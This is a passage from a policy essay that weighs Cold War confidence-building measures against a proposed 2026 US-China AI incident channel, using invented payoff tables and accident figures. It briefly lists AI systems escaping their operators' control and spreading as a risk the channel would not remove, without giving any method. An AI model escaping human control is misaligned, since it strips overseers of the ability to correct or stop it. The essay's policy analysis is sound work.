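Confidence-building measures and stronger agreements can coexist. Zagorski (2024) notes that such measures can stand alone, as in the Vienna Document, or form part of a treaty that limits weapons, as in the CFE Treaty. In Cold War Europe, talks on cutting forces began two years before the Helsinki Final Act and continued alongside the CSCE for more than a decade without producing cuts. It is hard to blame Helsinki for that, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact were free to agree on cuts at any time.

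A weak measure can displace a strong one only if governments might otherwise have adopted the strong one. The Trump administration's science adviser has said that the AI dialogue must not drift towards global governance, so for now the incident channel probably displaces very little. This could change if a serious accident led voters and legislators to demand limits on AI, because both governments could answer that they already had the incident channel. Since each government's public commitment is a single sentence, Desjardins's complaint about wasted effort seems weaker here, but her complaint about thin results is harder to answer.

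### Could they make things worse, or fail when it matters?

Critics asked early on whether the Helsinki measures might create false confidence, since an army could announce an exercise, invite observers and then attack. In a milder case in 1981, the Soviet Union staged large exercises near Poland to frighten Poland's reform movement. Darilek counts this as a misuse of the measures, because openness about an exercise can make a threat more visible to its target.

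Chinese officials make a related objection when they compare crisis channels to seat belts that encourage fast driving. For AI, the worry would be that governments and companies release riskier agents because they expect to be able to explain any accident. In an invented example, AI agents cause 100 cross-border accidents a year and 4% of them turn into crises, which makes four crises. If a channel cut the share to 2%, there would be two, and the channel would have to double the number of accidents before its benefit disappeared. That seems unlikely, since companies release agents mainly to make money and keep up with competitors, and few will take a diplomatic hotline into account. Militaries might respond more, because they weigh the risk of escalation when they plan operations near a rival.

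Another common complaint is that these measures work best when relations are good and nobody needs them. This is partly true. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, the Helsinki measures date from détente, and the most demanding European measures came as the Cold War was ending. But the Stockholm talks began at one of the Cold War's worst moments, and Darilek finds that the existing measures proved resilient through the early 1980s. Bad relations make these measures harder to use, but a decision to attack, such as Russia's in 2022, makes them nearly useless. In 1983, neither side wanted a war in Europe.

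There is good reason to negotiate confidence-building measures while relations are tolerable. Darilek thinks they have their best chance early in a rapprochement, when they need only a little political will. The US-China summits in 2026 may mark such a period. Staff who begin exchanging routine messages now would have some practice by the next dispute over Taiwan.

### What perfect measures would leave untouched

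Several of the main risks would remain even if every confidence-building measure proposed for AI worked perfectly, and every government answered its hotline, reported every serious incident within the hour and tested its models by an agreed method.

| Risk | What perfect measures would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A state mistakes an accident for an attack | Explain the event before anyone retaliates | The damage from the accident |
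| An AI system escapes its operators' control | Warn other countries and give them technical details | A system that may keep spreading |
| Criminals misuse a capable model | Alert likely victims | The model, which the criminals still have |
| A government attacks on purpose | Very little | Nearly all of the risk |
| Developers cut safety work to stay ahead | Show both sides what the tests found | The pressure to release first |
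| A company or state builds a system that nobody can control | Spread the warning signs | Its freedom to go ahead anyway |

Confidence-building measures would help most in preventing accidental war between states, which is what they were designed for. They would help with loss of control mainly by speeding up the response. At best, they would provide warnings of deliberate misuse.

Its effect on racing depends on why countries race. Some may race because they fear that the rival will, and others because they want to be ahead whatever the rival does. The invented scores below show how much one country values each outcome, with higher numbers being better:

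| The country's choice | Racing from fear: rival is careful | Racing from fear: rival races | Racing for advantage: rival is careful | Racing for advantage: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A country that races from fear does best by copying its rival. With these scores, it should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Good information could stop the race by raising that estimate from 40% to 60%, for example. Holst and Karen Melander had this kind of situation in mind when they wrote that confidence-building measures should convey "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". A country that races for advantage scores one point more by racing whether or not its rival is careful, so even perfect information about its rival would not change its choice.

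Fear and the desire for advantage probably both drive the race. President Trump's wish to keep the American lead sounds like racing for advantage, but Bessent's worry about China getting ahead sounds at least partly like fear. Sharing test results could also make the race worse if one country learned that it was further behind than it had thought. The leading proposal for an incident channel leaves out advance notice of large training runs, so a government could report every accident while secretly preparing a much more powerful model.

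### Limits first, or limits later?

People who want binding limits soon can argue that AI leaves no time to follow Europe's example of starting with confidence-building measures and negotiating limits later. It took 15 years to get from Helsinki to the CFE treaty, while frontier models change within months. If a future system could permanently escape human control, prompt notification that it had done so would help very little. Yet even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting with confidence-building, so it differs from more cautious proposals mostly in how quickly it would move to binding limits.

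On the other side, MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until the two governments trust each other more, and James Andrew Lewis doubts they have the data arms control would need. The CFE negotiators could count tanks. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably advanced chips, but a limit on chips would gradually lose its effect as developers learned to train better models with fewer of them. A government that accepted a limit it could not verify would also worry constantly that its rival was cheating. These are strong reasons to think a good treaty is out of reach today, but they don't show that governments should wait for trust. The CFE treaty followed a change of policy in Moscow, and something equally sudden, such as a frightening accident, could create an opening for AI limits.

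Working on verification first would prepare for that opening without requiring either country to accept a limit now. It also fits the European record better than a plan that relies on notices alone. Stockholm's most useful contribution to later treaties was the practice of letting foreigners inspect military activities, which Helsinki had lacked. An AI incident channel without checking is closer to the Helsinki measures. A small step towards Stockholm would be to let experts from the other country confirm that a published test result belongs to the model named in the report, if researchers can find a way to do this without exposing the model.

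The European process also gave states regular meetings at which they could propose stronger measures. One of the Helsinki follow-up meetings, in Madrid, produced the mandate for the Stockholm conference. The 2011 Vienna Document requires its members to meet at least every five years to update it, according to the OSCE's *Key documents*. In their public texts of September 2026, the US and China promised another exchange by November but set no regular review of the incident channel. A yearly review would take very little effort from either government, and it would give officials who want inspections a fixed date to propose them.
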